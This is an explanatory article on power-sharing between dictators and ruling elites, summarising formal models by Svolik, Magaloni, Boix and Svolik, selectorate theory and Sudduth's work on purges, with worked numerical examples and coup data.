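# Power-sharing between dictators and ruling elites, and the slide to personal rule

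## What does it mean for a dictator to share power?

In authoritarian power-sharing, a dictator and the people who keep him in office divide both the benefits of ruling and the means of defending their shares. A dictator, or leader, heads a government that voters did not choose in free and competitive elections. Dictators can be generals, monarchs, party secretaries or presidents who win rigged votes. Frantz and Ezrow estimate in *The Politics of Dictatorship* (2011) that such governments ran about a third of the world's countries in 2010.

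Many of these arrangements break down. Some leaders start as first among several powerful colleagues and end in personal rule, where one person decides policy, appointments and the use of force without needing the consent of anyone else in the elite. Political scientists call a regime's shift toward personal rule personalization.

### Why a dictator needs allies

Modern government is too complex for even the most dominant ruler to run alone, a point Frantz and Ezrow take from the political scientist Paul Lewis, who made it in 1978. The ruler has to delegate, which gives the people just below him some authority of their own. These elites, or allies, are the officers, party chiefs, princes, ministers or magnates whose support he needs or once needed.

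Which elites a dictator shares power with depends on the regime. Where a single party rules, they usually sit in its central committee or politburo (the small committee at the top of a communist party). In a military regime, they are the members of the junta and other senior officers. Some rulers pick their own circle. These allies tend to be weaker because they compete for the ruler's favor and have no party or army organization through which to bargain as a group.

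The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), uses the term ruling coalition for the supporters who, together with the leader, hold enough power to keep the regime in place. In this reference the term also includes the leader. Svolik's opening example is Bashar al-Asad, who trained as an eye doctor and was working in London when his older brother, the intended heir to the Syrian presidency, died in a car accident in 1994. When Asad took office in July 2000, he did not control enough resources to govern alone, so he relied on a coalition his father had built from old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and officials of the ruling Baath Party. A leader may need such people less if he has independent revenue, meaning income he can collect without the agreement of elites, a parliament or taxpayers.

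People whose support keeps a government in power can often remove its leader. Nigerian officers overthrew their colleague Yakubu Gowon in 1975 because they found him indecisive and because, as Frantz and Ezrow recount, he no longer consulted the Supreme Military Council. In Argentina, members of the junta removed Roberto Viola in 1981 after he opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet.

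### A bargain with no referee

Suppose a general offers a dictator his loyalty in return for a ministry and its income. If the dictator breaks the deal, the general cannot sue him as a company could sue a supplier that defaulted. No independent authority can enforce agreements among the leader, his allies and the agents who carry out repression, which Svolik treats as one of two basic conditions of authoritarian politics. The other is that violence is always available as a last resort for settling disputes.

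Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) that a dictatorship's courts and legislature end up serving the interests of whoever appoints their members. Meng, Paine and Powell are a little more hopeful in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (2023), because judges in plainly authoritarian regimes sometimes rule against the executive, and a ruler who ignores them or closes the court may lose investment and legitimacy. Their strongest example is the American South from the 1890s to the 1960s, where the Democratic Party held power in the states through voter suppression and coercion. The US Supreme Court struck down the party's whites-only primaries in 1944, and the states could not easily defy it. But this was a federal court that the state governments did not control, and a national dictator has no such court above him.

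The result is a commitment problem, in which allies do not believe the leader's promises because nobody can force him to keep them. Magaloni models this as a short game. An ally first either puts his effort into the regime or builds a conspiracy, at a cost *c*. The dictator then decides whether to grant him a concession worth *t*, and finally the ally decides whether to rebel. The prize is the top office. If the office yields *Oₜ* in each period, and *δ* (between 0 and 1) is the weight players give to the next period relative to the present one, then holding it permanently is worth *O = Oₜ / (1 − δ)*.

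In Magaloni's model, an ally who stays loyal has built no organization, so he has no chance of toppling the dictator. The dictator keeps *O − t* if he pays the ally *t* and *O* if he does not, so he pays the ally nothing.

A conspirator has more to work with. His organization gives him a fraction *f* of the value of office even if he never uses it to attack, perhaps because it controls some territory and taxes it. It also gives him a probability *v* of winning a rebellion, which costs him a further *r*. Leaving the concession aside, he expects *vO − c − r* if he rebels and *fO − c* if he holds back, so he rebels whenever

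*(v − f)O > r*.

The concession would not change this comparison, because the dictator has to hand it over before the ally makes his last move, and the ally keeps it whatever he does. So the dictator has no reason to make the concession, whether the ally is weak or strong.

An invented example shows what both men lose when the dictator cannot make a believable promise to reward loyalty. Suppose the office is worth 100, with *f* = 0.1, *v* = 0.4, *c* = 15 and *r* = 10. The ally gets 0 from loyalty and 40 − 15 − 10 = 15 from conspiracy followed by rebellion, so he rebels. The dictator can then expect 60 at most. If the dictator could promise 20 in return for loyalty and the ally believed him, the ally would get 20 and the dictator 80, which both would prefer.

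The game is deliberately simple. The leader and his ally meet only once, whereas a real leader faces the same colleagues month after month, and cheating one of them warns the others. The game's result also depends heavily on the assumption that a loyal ally has no chance of removing the leader. In practice, many loyal allies command troops. If an ally holds real power without having to plot for it, the leader has a reason to keep paying him.

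### Sharing power and handing out money

The definition used here centers on that difference. Meng and colleagues count a deal between a ruler and a potential challenger as power-sharing only if it both divides the spoils and reallocates power so that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. They observe that most earlier definitions focus on how the spoils are divided, and few explicitly address enforcement.

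A deal that meets only the first requirement is a spoils transfer, a payment that gives the recipient no means of securing the next one. Their example is Saudi Arabia and its oil-rich neighbors on the Arabian Peninsula, where citizens receive lucrative public-sector jobs and in return forgo political organization. Such a bargain can last for decades and make many families comfortable. But if the ruler decides to cut salaries, the employees have no organization with which to stop him. A prince living on an allowance or a businessman living on state contracts can be in much the same position as these ordinary citizens.

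A minister of defense gets more than a salary and the other perks of high office. He also controls the armed forces, has a say in appointing and moving their officers, and deals directly with troop commanders. If the leader tries to push him out, he and his friends can credibly threaten a coup. Meng and colleagues therefore treat naming a separate defense minister as a real transfer of power, unlike cases where the leader abolishes the post, leaves it vacant or takes it himself. The title is only a rough guide to whether power is shared, since a leader can give it to a crony with no following in the army.

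This kind of enforcement puts the leader at risk, because soldiers who can protect a minister's share can also seize the leader's. Meng and colleagues call this the threat-enhancing effect of sharing power, and because of it they consider the net effect on a leader's survival ambiguous. A leader may well prefer to give ministers money but keep control of the soldiers.

### How dictators lose office

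Svolik checked whether dictators fall to crowds in the main square, as journalists tend to picture it. He examined all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He left out leaders who died naturally or left by the rules, for instance because they lost an election, a ruling committee voted them out or the crown passed to an heir. He reasoned that nonconstitutional exits were the most likely to have been against the leader's will. He could establish clearly how 303 of the 316 fell.

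| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share of the 303 clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders ("coup") | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than six times as many leaders as popular uprisings did. Svolik defines a coup broadly, as the forced removal of a leader by any regime insider, military or civilian, whether from his inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus. He therefore includes both the officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 and Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership arranged and the party's Central Committee approved. Counting only military coups would give a smaller number.

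The line between dictators removed by insiders and those removed by crowds is blurred. Svolik gives Nicolae Ceaușescu's fall in Romania in 1989 as an example of a popular uprising, but the uprising succeeded after the army refused to go on using force against the protesters.

The two-thirds figure is the insiders' share of forced removals, not of all the ways dictators leave office. The documentation of *svolik_leader*, a public version of Svolik's data, lists 708 spells in office, 643 of them with a recorded exit. Coups account for 202 of these exits, or about 31 percent. Another 86 leaders left through sickness or death, and many of the rest left through elections, agreements or the end of an interim term. The same documentation records violence in fewer than a fifth of exits. This is compatible with Svolik's view of violence as the final arbiter, since a leader who sees that he has lost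 the army may leave without a fight.

The ways autocrats lose power have also changed over time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (2014), extended the data to 2012. Coups, which they define as illegal seizures of power by the military, removed about half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 percent in the last decade of their data. Revolts rose from 4 percent of exits to 12 percent after the Cold War, and to one in four in 2010–2012, the years of the Arab uprisings. Svolik's total is therefore an average over a period in which coups became much less common. The decline does not by itself show that allies have become weaker, because an effective threat can keep a leader to the bargain without being carried out.

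### Contested and established autocracy

Svolik calls an attempt by elites to remove their leader an "allies' rebellion". He takes the term from the right to a "baronial rebellion" that he finds in Magna Carta, the 1215 charter between King John of England and his barons. An allies' rebellion is usually a coup, but it can also be a hostile vote in a ruling committee. His main distinction is whether the allies can still credibly threaten to rebel.

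In a contested autocracy, the leader may be much stronger than any one of his allies and may get away with a lot, but if he takes too much power, they have a real chance of removing him. In an established autocracy, the leader has so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik set out these two types in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). Established autocracy describes the balance of power, while personal rule describes how decisions are made. The two usually go together, though a leader whom nobody can remove might still choose to consult his allies.

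Svolik points out that the idea is old. Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine political writer, compared two monarchs of the early sixteenth century. The King of France lived among lords of ancient family who had their own subjects and privileges, and he could not take those privileges away without endangering himself. The Turkish sultan governed through ministers who were his slaves, and he moved them from province to province as he liked. Machiavelli was interested in conquest. An invader could always find some discontented French baron to let him in, while the sultan's servants were hard to corrupt and had no followers to bring with them. The French lords' independent power made them useful to an invader, but it also protected them from their king.

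A leader can change from one type to the other. Historians similarly distinguish Stalin before the purges of the 1930s from Stalin after them. Once a leader has made this change, his allies seldom end his rule. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi. This affects how to read the table above, which leaves out leaders who were too strong to remove and died naturally in office.

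Outsiders cannot easily tell which type a regime belongs to. Ten years without a plot could mean that the allies are helpless, or that they are strong and the leader avoids provoking them.

Svolik's central claim is that allies constrain a leader only while they can credibly threaten to remove him. Titles, committees and written rules may help them see what he is doing, but on this view they fail once that threat has gone. Meng and colleagues allow for other constraints. Allies may be able to punish a leader by withdrawing their support instead of revolting, and a ruler who has given others control over part of the agenda must work to take it back. The disagreement matters most for elites who control money or hold a veto but command no troops. If Svolik is right, a leader will break his bargain with them when it suits him, while Meng and colleagues allow that he may decide breaking it isn't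 worth the effort or the loss of support.

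## When is the elites' threat to remove a leader credible?

A threat to remove a leader is credible if his allies would want to carry it out once he had broken his promise. Whether a single general or minister would want to depends largely on what his colleagues do. Joining a move against the leader is fairly safe and may benefit him if most of them take part, but he may be killed if they don't.

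The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coups around the world in his book *Seizing Power*, with a close look at seven attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's review, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh sees a coup as a coordination game rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. Each officer wants to do what he expects the others to do, so plotters try to convince the rest of the military that nearly everyone already supports them, for example by seizing the main radio station.

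Boix and Svolik (2013) model this power-sharing problem in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*. In their model, the threat of rebellion weakens as the leader's share of power grows.

### The allies' problem

Suppose the total power in a country is 1. The leader directly controls a share *λ*. He needs a share *κ₀* to rule, and if *λ* is smaller than *κ₀*, he recruits allies who bring the missing *κ₀ − λ*. There are many allies, each too weak to matter alone.

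Nobody knows exactly how much power it would take to survive a rebellion. Call the true amount *κ*. A high *κ* means that the regime is weak, because the leader would need a great deal of support to hold on. If a fraction *ρ* of the allies join a challenger, the leader keeps *λ + (1 − ρ)(κ₀ − λ)*, and he falls if this is less than *κ*. The rebellion therefore succeeds when

*ρ > (κ₀ − κ) / (κ₀ − λ)*.

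| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *λ* | Share of power the leader controls himself |
| *κ₀* | Share he needs to rule, and so the size of the coalition he builds |
| *κ* | Share he would actually need to survive a rebellion |
| *ρ* | Fraction of the allies who rebel |
| *bI* | What an ally gets from the incumbent for staying loyal, if the incumbent survives |
| *bC* | What an ally gets from the challenger for joining a rebellion that succeeds |
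| *r* | Punishment for joining a rebellion that fails |

An ally who stays loyal to a leader who then falls gets nothing.

Suppose *λ* = 0.3 and *κ₀* = 0.7. If *κ* is below 0.3, the leader survives even if every ally deserts him, so nobody should rebel. If it is above 0.7, even a tiny rebellion succeeds, so everyone should join. Between these values, the outcome depends on what the allies expect of each other. At *κ* = 0.5, for example, a rebellion needs half the allies. It succeeds if each ally expects the others to rebel, because then they all do, but the leader survives if each expects the others to stay loyal, because then they all stay loyal.

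In an earlier draft, Boix and Svolik compare this to the Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if enough of them take part. They point out that within this middle range, if the allies know all the facts, the leader's rewards and punishments don't affect whether a rebellion succeeds. The outcome depends on what each ally believes the others will do. Even if a leader doubled the punishment for treason, the theory would still allow a rebellion to either succeed or fail.

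### How private doubts produce a single outcome

Boix and Svolik get around this with global games, a method introduced by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme and surveyed in *Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000). They assume that each ally has his own slightly inaccurate estimate of how weak the regime is. One minister may have heard that a garrison commander is wavering, while another has heard that he is only ill. Neither minister knows exactly what the other has heard.

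This small change leaves only one possible outcome. An ally whose estimate of *κ* is well above 0.7 rebels whatever he thinks of his colleagues. An ally whose estimate is just under 0.7 knows that many colleagues probably have estimates above 0.7 and will rebel, and that at this level a rebellion needs very few people, so he rebels too. That makes rebellion attractive to someone with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down. A similar chain runs upward from 0.3, where allies who are sure to stay loyal make loyalty safer for those with slightly higher estimates. The two chains meet at a cutoff, *κ\**, above which allies rebel and below which they stay loyal.

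To find the cutoff, consider an ally whose estimate is exactly *κ\**. If the errors are small, he has no reason to think his estimate is nearer the top of the group's than the bottom, so he regards every value of *ρ* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after the mathematician Laplace, who recommended treating unknown possibilities as equally probable.

Let *ρ\** be the fraction of allies the rebellion needs when *κ* equals *κ\**. For this ally, *ρ\** is also the probability that the rebellion fails. He is indifferent between loyalty and rebellion when

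*ρ\* bI = (1 − ρ\*) bC − ρ\* r*,

which gives *ρ\* = bC / (bC + bI + r)*. Putting this into the earlier condition for success gives

*κ\* = κ₀ − ρ\*(κ₀ − λ) = (λbC + κ₀(bI + r)) / (bC + bI + r)*.

The cutoff is a weighted average of the leader's own power, *λ*, and the power he needs, *κ₀*. A higher cutoff is good for the leader, because the regime must then look weaker before his allies rebel. The challenger's offer lowers the cutoff towards *λ*. The leader can raise it towards *κ₀* by paying his allies more or punishing failed rebels more harshly. He can also raise it by taking more power for himself, which increases *λ*.

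In the earlier draft, the allies were unsure how much the challenger would pay them, rather than how weak the regime was. That version also has a single equilibrium, so the method does not depend on uncertainty about the regime's weakness in particular.

### When the leader keeps his promise

Suppose the leader stops paying, so that *bI* = 0. If every value of *κ* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that a rebellion succeeds is the chance that *κ* is above the cutoff:

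*φ = 1 − κ\* = 1 − (λbC + κ₀r) / (bC + r)*.

With *κ₀* = 0.7 and *bC* = *r* = 1, this comes to *φ* = 0.65 − *λ*/2. A leader with 0.3 of the power then faces a 50 percent chance of overthrow if he cheats. He could reduce it to 40 percent by raising his share of power to 0.5. Tripling the punishment for failed rebels would have the same effect.

Whether the leader cheats depends on what he gains by it. In each period, ruling yields benefits worth 1 in good times, which come with probability *p*, and nothing in a crisis. The leader has promised his allies a share *β* of the benefits, to divide among themselves. Without a council or legislature where they can check the accounts, allies who receive nothing cannot tell a crisis from a theft, so he faces the same risk *φ* in both cases. A simplifying assumption is that allies never rebel in a period when he has given them their full share.

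Let *V* be the value of holding office for a leader who keeps his promise, and let *δ* again be the weight he puts on the next period. In good times, paying the allies gives him *1 − β + δV*. If he cheats, he has the whole 1 and the same future, but only if he survives, which is worth *(1 − φ)(1 + δV)*. Paying is at least as good when

*φ(1 + δV) ≥ β*.

On the left is what he can expect to lose by cheating, and on the right is what he saves. The value of office follows from what happens in good times and in a crisis:

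*V = p(1 − β + δV) + (1 − p)(1 − φ)δV*,

so that *V = p(1 − β) / (1 − δ[1 − (1 − p)φ])*.

If *β* is no larger than *φ*, he pays however impatient he is. Otherwise, he pays only if

*δ ≥ (β − φ) / ((β − φ)[1 − (1 − p)φ] + φp(1 − β))*.

The table shows an invented example in which the leader has promised 60 percent of the benefits (*β* = 0.6) and good times occur in four out of five periods (*p* = 0.8).

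| Leader's share of power, *λ* | Cutoff, *κ\** | Chance of overthrow if he stops paying, *φ* | Least patience at which he keeps paying, *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | any |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | – | – | needs no allies |

At *λ* = 0.1, even a leader who cares only about the present shares the benefits as agreed, because cheating would gain him 60 percent of them at a 60 percent risk of losing everything. A leader with *δ* = 0.7 still does so when he holds half the power, but not when he holds 0.65. At that point his allies are less able to punish him, though he may be no greedier than before.

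At *λ* = 0.7, the leader no longer needs anyone's support. As he approaches this point, the chance of overthrow falls towards 0.3 rather than zero, because there is a 0.3 chance that *κ* is above 0.7 and the regime is so weak that even a handful of rebels could bring it down. Only the rest of *φ* comes from the power the allies hold. That part shrinks from 0.3 in the first row to 0.025 in the fourth, where the allies depend almost entirely on the regime happening to be weak.

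The example also fixes the promise at 60 percent, though a stronger leader would probably offer less. With half the power, he would honor a promise of 40 percent however impatient he was, because *β* would then equal *φ*. Allies who saw their position weakening could therefore preserve the bargain for a while by accepting a smaller share.

### Public signals and the evidence from coups

Theorists disagree about what makes rebellions succeed. Some, such as the economist Roger Myerson, emphasize shared expectations that help allies act together. Boix and Svolik accept that such expectations could matter, but they use their model to argue that, with so much at stake, the distribution of power and the rewards for loyalty matter more. Singh's example of the plotters at the radio station suggests that expectations may matter more than Boix and Svolik think, since a broadcast does not add to the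 plotters' military strength.

Unlike a rumor, a broadcast reaches every officer, and each knows that the others have heard it too. The single equilibrium depends on private information being precise enough relative to public information of this kind. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Morris and Shin list a recent criticism of the method, that public information such as market prices can help people coordinate and so bring back several possible outcomes. A broadcast could do the same, and so could a parade at which every general stands beside the leader. Boix and Svolik's formula therefore fits better when allies are still sounding each other out in secret than when a coup is already under way.

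Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fitted a related model to data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Their data contain 839 country-years with a coup attempt, 376 of them successful. They had no direct count of participants, so they assumed that attempts labeled "popular" drew at least 90 percent of potential participants and those labeled "conspiratorial" drew at most 10 percent.

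| Type of attempt | Succeeded | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial | 0 | 198 | 0% |
| Neither | 305 | 559 | 55% |
| Popular | 71 | 82 | 87% |

These figures fit the idea that a coup succeeds when enough people join, but they are weak evidence for it. A plot that the police uncover before it starts will look conspiratorial and is certain to fail, so the zero may reflect how plots were labeled more than how many people took part. An attempt may also look popular because people joined once they could see it was winning.

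Baker and colleagues also estimated how noisy the participants' private information was. Their model has a single equilibrium if the noise is less than about 2.5 times as large as the unexplained variation in regime strength. They estimated this ratio at about 1.0 in the simplest version of the model and typically about 1.75 in fuller versions. But they assumed a single equilibrium to make these estimates, so the result is more a check that the model is consistent with itself than a test of whether real coups work this way.

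Laboratory experiments test the theory more directly, and Baker and colleagues report that they have given it only limited support. Models in which people think just a few steps ahead about each other often fit better. Morris and Shin partly answer this by pointing out that players do not need to work through the whole chain of reasoning. They would reach the same decision by assuming that every level of participation is equally likely and choosing their best response. Real officers may not do that either, so it seems safer to trust the formula to show which changes help the leader than to give the exact odds.

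### Selectorate theory and the price of loyalty

Allies who could easily remove a leader may still keep him because they don't trust his replacement. This is the main idea of selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, of size *S*, consists of everyone who could become one of a leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition, of size *W*, consists of those whose support he needs now. Harvard Growth Lab's talk on the theory, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, gives company shareholders and the Saudi royal family as examples of people with a formal say in choosing a leader.

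Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, present a simple version of the theory with a single period. The government has revenue *R*. To take power, a challenger has to win over at least one member of the leader's coalition, and he can promise each of his supporters at most *R/W*. Once in office, though, he will fill his coalition with the *W* people he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. A defector therefore has only a *W/S* chance of keeping his place. To him, the challenger's best offer is worth

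*(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S*.

The leader only has to match that. He pays *R/S* to each supporter and keeps *R(1 − W/S)* for himself.

Suppose that *R* = 100 and *S* = 1,000, so that the leader must pay each supporter 0.1. With a coalition of 10, he pays 1 in total and keeps 99. A challenger could promise each of the ten supporters 10, a hundred times what they get now, and still fail to tempt them, because each would have only a one in a hundred chance of collecting it. With a coalition of 500, the challenger can promise only 0.2 each, but a defector has an even chance of collecting it. The leader must therefore still pay each supporter 0.1, so he pays 50 in total and keeps 50.

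Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the theory helps explain why some highly personal rulers can rob even their inner circle and stay in power. They also acknowledge a small inconsistency in the simple version, where the challenger can commit to how much he will pay but not to whom. It disappears in the full theory, where the game continues indefinitely and a defector receives the challenger's first payment but can't count on later ones.

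A bigger problem is the assumption that allies are safe with their current leader. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, notes that this fits Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-un badly, since they all purged their inner circles. It fits Hu Jintao better, since he left the Chinese party leadership largely intact in the 2000s. Zeilberger shows that if allies are as uncertain of their future under the leader as under the challenger, the leader must match the challenger's best offer in full.

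In the example with a coalition of 10, that would mean paying each man 10 and keeping nothing. In a less extreme case, an ally might see one chance in ten of keeping his place under the present leader, and by the same arithmetic his price would rise from 0.1 to 1. Because fear can raise the price of loyalty in this way, Zeilberger draws the odd conclusion that members of an inner circle may have a reason to permit purges. But a purge that also left the survivors unable to defect would not raise their pay.

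The theory's key quantities are also hard to determine in dictatorships. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson question how useful the concepts are where formal rules for replacing a leader don't exist or don't matter. A party's statutes may give the choice to several hundred delegates when everyone knows that six men will decide. The amount the theory predicts a leader must pay for loyalty depends greatly on whether *S* is taken to be the six men, the several hundred delegates or the whole party.

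### What each theory leaves out

In selectorate theory, the leader falls as soon as one member of his coalition prefers the challenger. Coalition members have no trouble acting together and risk no punishment if their attempt to remove him fails. Boix and Svolik include both the difficulty of acting together and the risk of punishment, but they treat the value of the challenger's offer as given and do not ask why the rebels should believe it.

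The two accounts can be combined by supposing that a challenger promises each ally a reward worth 1, but each ally thinks he has only a one in ten chance of receiving it. The expected reward, *bC* in the Boix and Svolik formula, then falls from 1 to 0.1. For a leader with a tenth of the power, the chance of overthrow if he cheats drops from 60 percent to about 35 percent. If the allies trusted the challenger, this leader would keep his promise however impatient he was, but now he does so only if his discount factor, *δ*, is at least 0.72. A leader with 0.65 of the power faces a similar threshold when everyone trusts the challenger. Allies can therefore hold most of the power and still be unable to make a credible threat, because they have nobody they would trust to take over.

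Both theories also take the leader's strength as fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues start from given sizes of *W* and *S*, and the formula for *κ\** starts from a given *λ*. Neither explains how a leader who begins with a tenth of the power could end up with two-thirds of it while his allies still had the means to stop him. Boix and Svolik do test the effect of shifts in the balance of power, using export concentration and the end of the Cold War as signs of them, but these changes come from outside the bargain. A leader who can turn the money he withholds today into more power tomorrow has a further reason to cheat, which the condition *φ(1 + δV) ≥ β* does not include.

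## How does a leader become unchallengeable by small steps?

A leader with a tenth of the power would have trouble seizing two-thirds of it in one move, because his allies would notice while they could still stop him. He may do better by taking a little at a time. He can give a garrison to a loyal officer, bring a ministry's budget under his own office, or leave a dead rival's post empty. His allies may see each move as too minor to justify a coup, and by the time he has made enough of them, they may have little chance of removing him.

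Svolik turned this idea into a dynamic model in 2009 and returned to it in *And Then There Was One!*, the chapter on the path to personal dictatorship in his 2012 book.

### A contest repeated many times

In each round of the model, the leader can respect the existing division of power or use his position to take more. His allies then decide whether to rebel. They have only imperfect information about what he has done, and their rebellion may fail. If he survives, he keeps what he gained, and a later rebellion is less likely to succeed. Enough such gains turn a contested autocracy into an established one.

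Gehlbach and colleagues attribute this outcome to imperfect information combined with the commitment problem. If a leader could bind himself to stop after one small gain, his allies could safely accept it. But he can't, so each gain makes the next one more dangerous to them. If his allies could see everything he did, the leader in Svolik's model would not try to gain power, because they would rather rebel at once than wait until they were weaker.

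Poor information makes the threat of rebellion hard to use. Suppose the leader makes a grab for power in one round out of five. His allies notice something suspicious in 40 percent of the rounds with a grab and in 10 percent of the rounds without one. True and false alarms then each occur in 8 percent of all rounds (0.2 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.1), so if the allies rebel at every alarm, half their rebellions will be against a leader who made no grab that round. If they wait for better evidence, they will miss more than the 60 percent of grabs they already miss.

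### Why few leaders get all the way

A leader who faces even a modest risk at each step is unlikely to survive many steps. If each power grab has a 20 percent chance of triggering a successful rebellion, a leader who needs five grabs has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of surviving them all, and one who needs ten has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰).

Smaller steps therefore help only if they are much safer. Suppose the leader splits each of his five grabs in two. If halving the size of a grab also halves the risk, to 0.1, his chance of getting through all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so he has gained almost nothing. If halving the size cuts the risk to 0.05, because his allies hardly notice such small changes, his chance rises to about 60 percent. Gradual methods work best where allies overlook or excuse small violations.

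In this arithmetic every grab is equally dangerous, but in Svolik's model each successful grab makes the leader safer. The formula from Boix and Svolik can show how much difference that makes. With the same numbers as before, allies who know that the leader has broken the bargain overthrow him with probability 0.65 − *λ*/2, where *λ* is his share of power. Suppose that they discover a grab in time with probability 0.4, and that each grab he survives adds 0.1 to his share. He no longer needs allies once his share reaches 0.7.

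| Leader's share before the grab | Chance of overthrow if the allies find out | Risk from this grab | Chance of getting from here to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 47% |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 72% |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 86% |

Many leaders in this position would not start. Suppose personal rule is worth twice as much to a leader as keeping to the bargain, being overthrown is worth nothing, and he must either go all the way or stay where he is. He then gains from trying only if his chance of success is above 50 percent. A leader with 0.3 of the power has a 47 percent chance and keeps to the bargain, while one with 0.4 has a 59 percent chance and begins. A stroke of luck, such as the death of a powerful colleague, could move a leader from 0.3 to 0.4 without any change in his ambitions.

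Personal rule is thus possible but uncommon in this kind of model, because some leaders never try for it and many who try lose office before they succeed. The model also implies that a leader's risk of removal by allies declines with time in office, because leaders who last have usually gained power. Svolik argues that the theory accounts for the large differences in how long dictators last.

### Does the danger really fall with time?

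A falling risk of losing office would be only weak evidence for this theory. Imagine a group of dictators whose power never changes. Half have a 20 percent chance of losing office each year and the other half a 2 percent chance. The average risk in the first year is 11 percent. By the tenth year, most of the vulnerable leaders have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 4.5 percent. An observer who looked only at the averages might think that dictators were consolidating their power, even though none of them had become safer.

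How a leader's risk of a coup changes over time also depends on how the leader came to power. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, studied 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders who had come to power without a coup faced their highest risk of a successful coup at the beginning, as one would expect from Svolik's model. But for leaders who had taken power in a coup, the risk started low and rose quickly. Their risk was lower than the other leaders' by a statistically clear margin only in about the first three years.

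Sudduth attributes this early safety to the successful coup itself. Every officer has just seen that enough armed men support the new leader to overthrow a government. An officer who dislikes him will expect few others to join a plot, so he won't join one either. After a few years the coup is weaker evidence of who is loyal now, and officers who once thought they were alone may start to find partners.

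### Purging while the allies are weak

A dictator who purges his officers when he most fears a coup may provoke one. In Uganda, Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, but Amin still had the support of most of the army and overthrew Obote in 1971. In 1999, Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Officers refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

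Secrecy also can't explain every successful purge. Sudduth points out that dictators often carry out purges in front of other insiders, partly to frighten those who are watching. When Saddam Hussein suspected officers of disloyalty, he typically named them in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. In Svolik's model, allies who could see such a move clearly would rebel before it weakened them. Sudduth asks when they would choose to tolerate it instead.

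Sudduth's model has two periods, and the dictator and the elite both know everything relevant. In the first period, a coup would succeed with probability *p₁*. The dictator chooses the severity of the purge, *c*, and any purge lowers his payoff by *k*. The elite can rebel at once or wait. If it waits, its chance of success in the second period is *p₂ / (1 + c)*, where *p₂* is the chance without a purge. The purge takes effect only in the second period because dismissed officers still have followers for a while, as Musharraf did.

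Holding power after a coup is worth *π*, which is less than 1 because fighting destroys some of the benefits. An immediate coup is therefore worth *p₁π* to the elite. If it waits, the dictator will offer it just enough in the second period to prevent a coup, which is *p₂π / (1 + c)*. The elite tolerates the purge as long as waiting is worth at least as much as rebelling, or

*c ≤ p₂ / p₁ − 1*.

This allows a purge only if *p₁* is smaller than *p₂*, that is, if the elite is weaker now than it expects to be later. Suppose *p₁* = 0.2, *p₂* = 0.5 and *π* = 0.8. The elite will tolerate any purge up to *c* = 1.5. A purge of that size cuts its future chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, which is no better than its chance now. The dictator then has to offer it only 0.16 of the benefits instead of 0.40. He gains 0.24, so he goes ahead if the purge costs him no more than that.

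If the elite is temporarily strong, with *p₁* = 0.5 and *p₂* = 0.2, purging is pointless. The elite expects 0.40 from an immediate coup and at most 0.16 from waiting, so it rebels even without a purge. Sudduth notes that a fuller version could let the dictator try to buy off the elite in the first period, but he would still have no reason to purge.

This gives leaders a second way to take power by steps. In Svolik's account, allies miss or misread what the leader is doing, whereas in Sudduth's they understand it but let it happen because fighting now would be worse for them.

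To test the theory, Sudduth used news reports to record when leaders dismissed, demoted or replaced potentially disloyal people with access to armed force, including defense and interior ministers. Such purges occurred in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years. Sudduth did not count the removal of officers who had openly fought the new leader during his coup.

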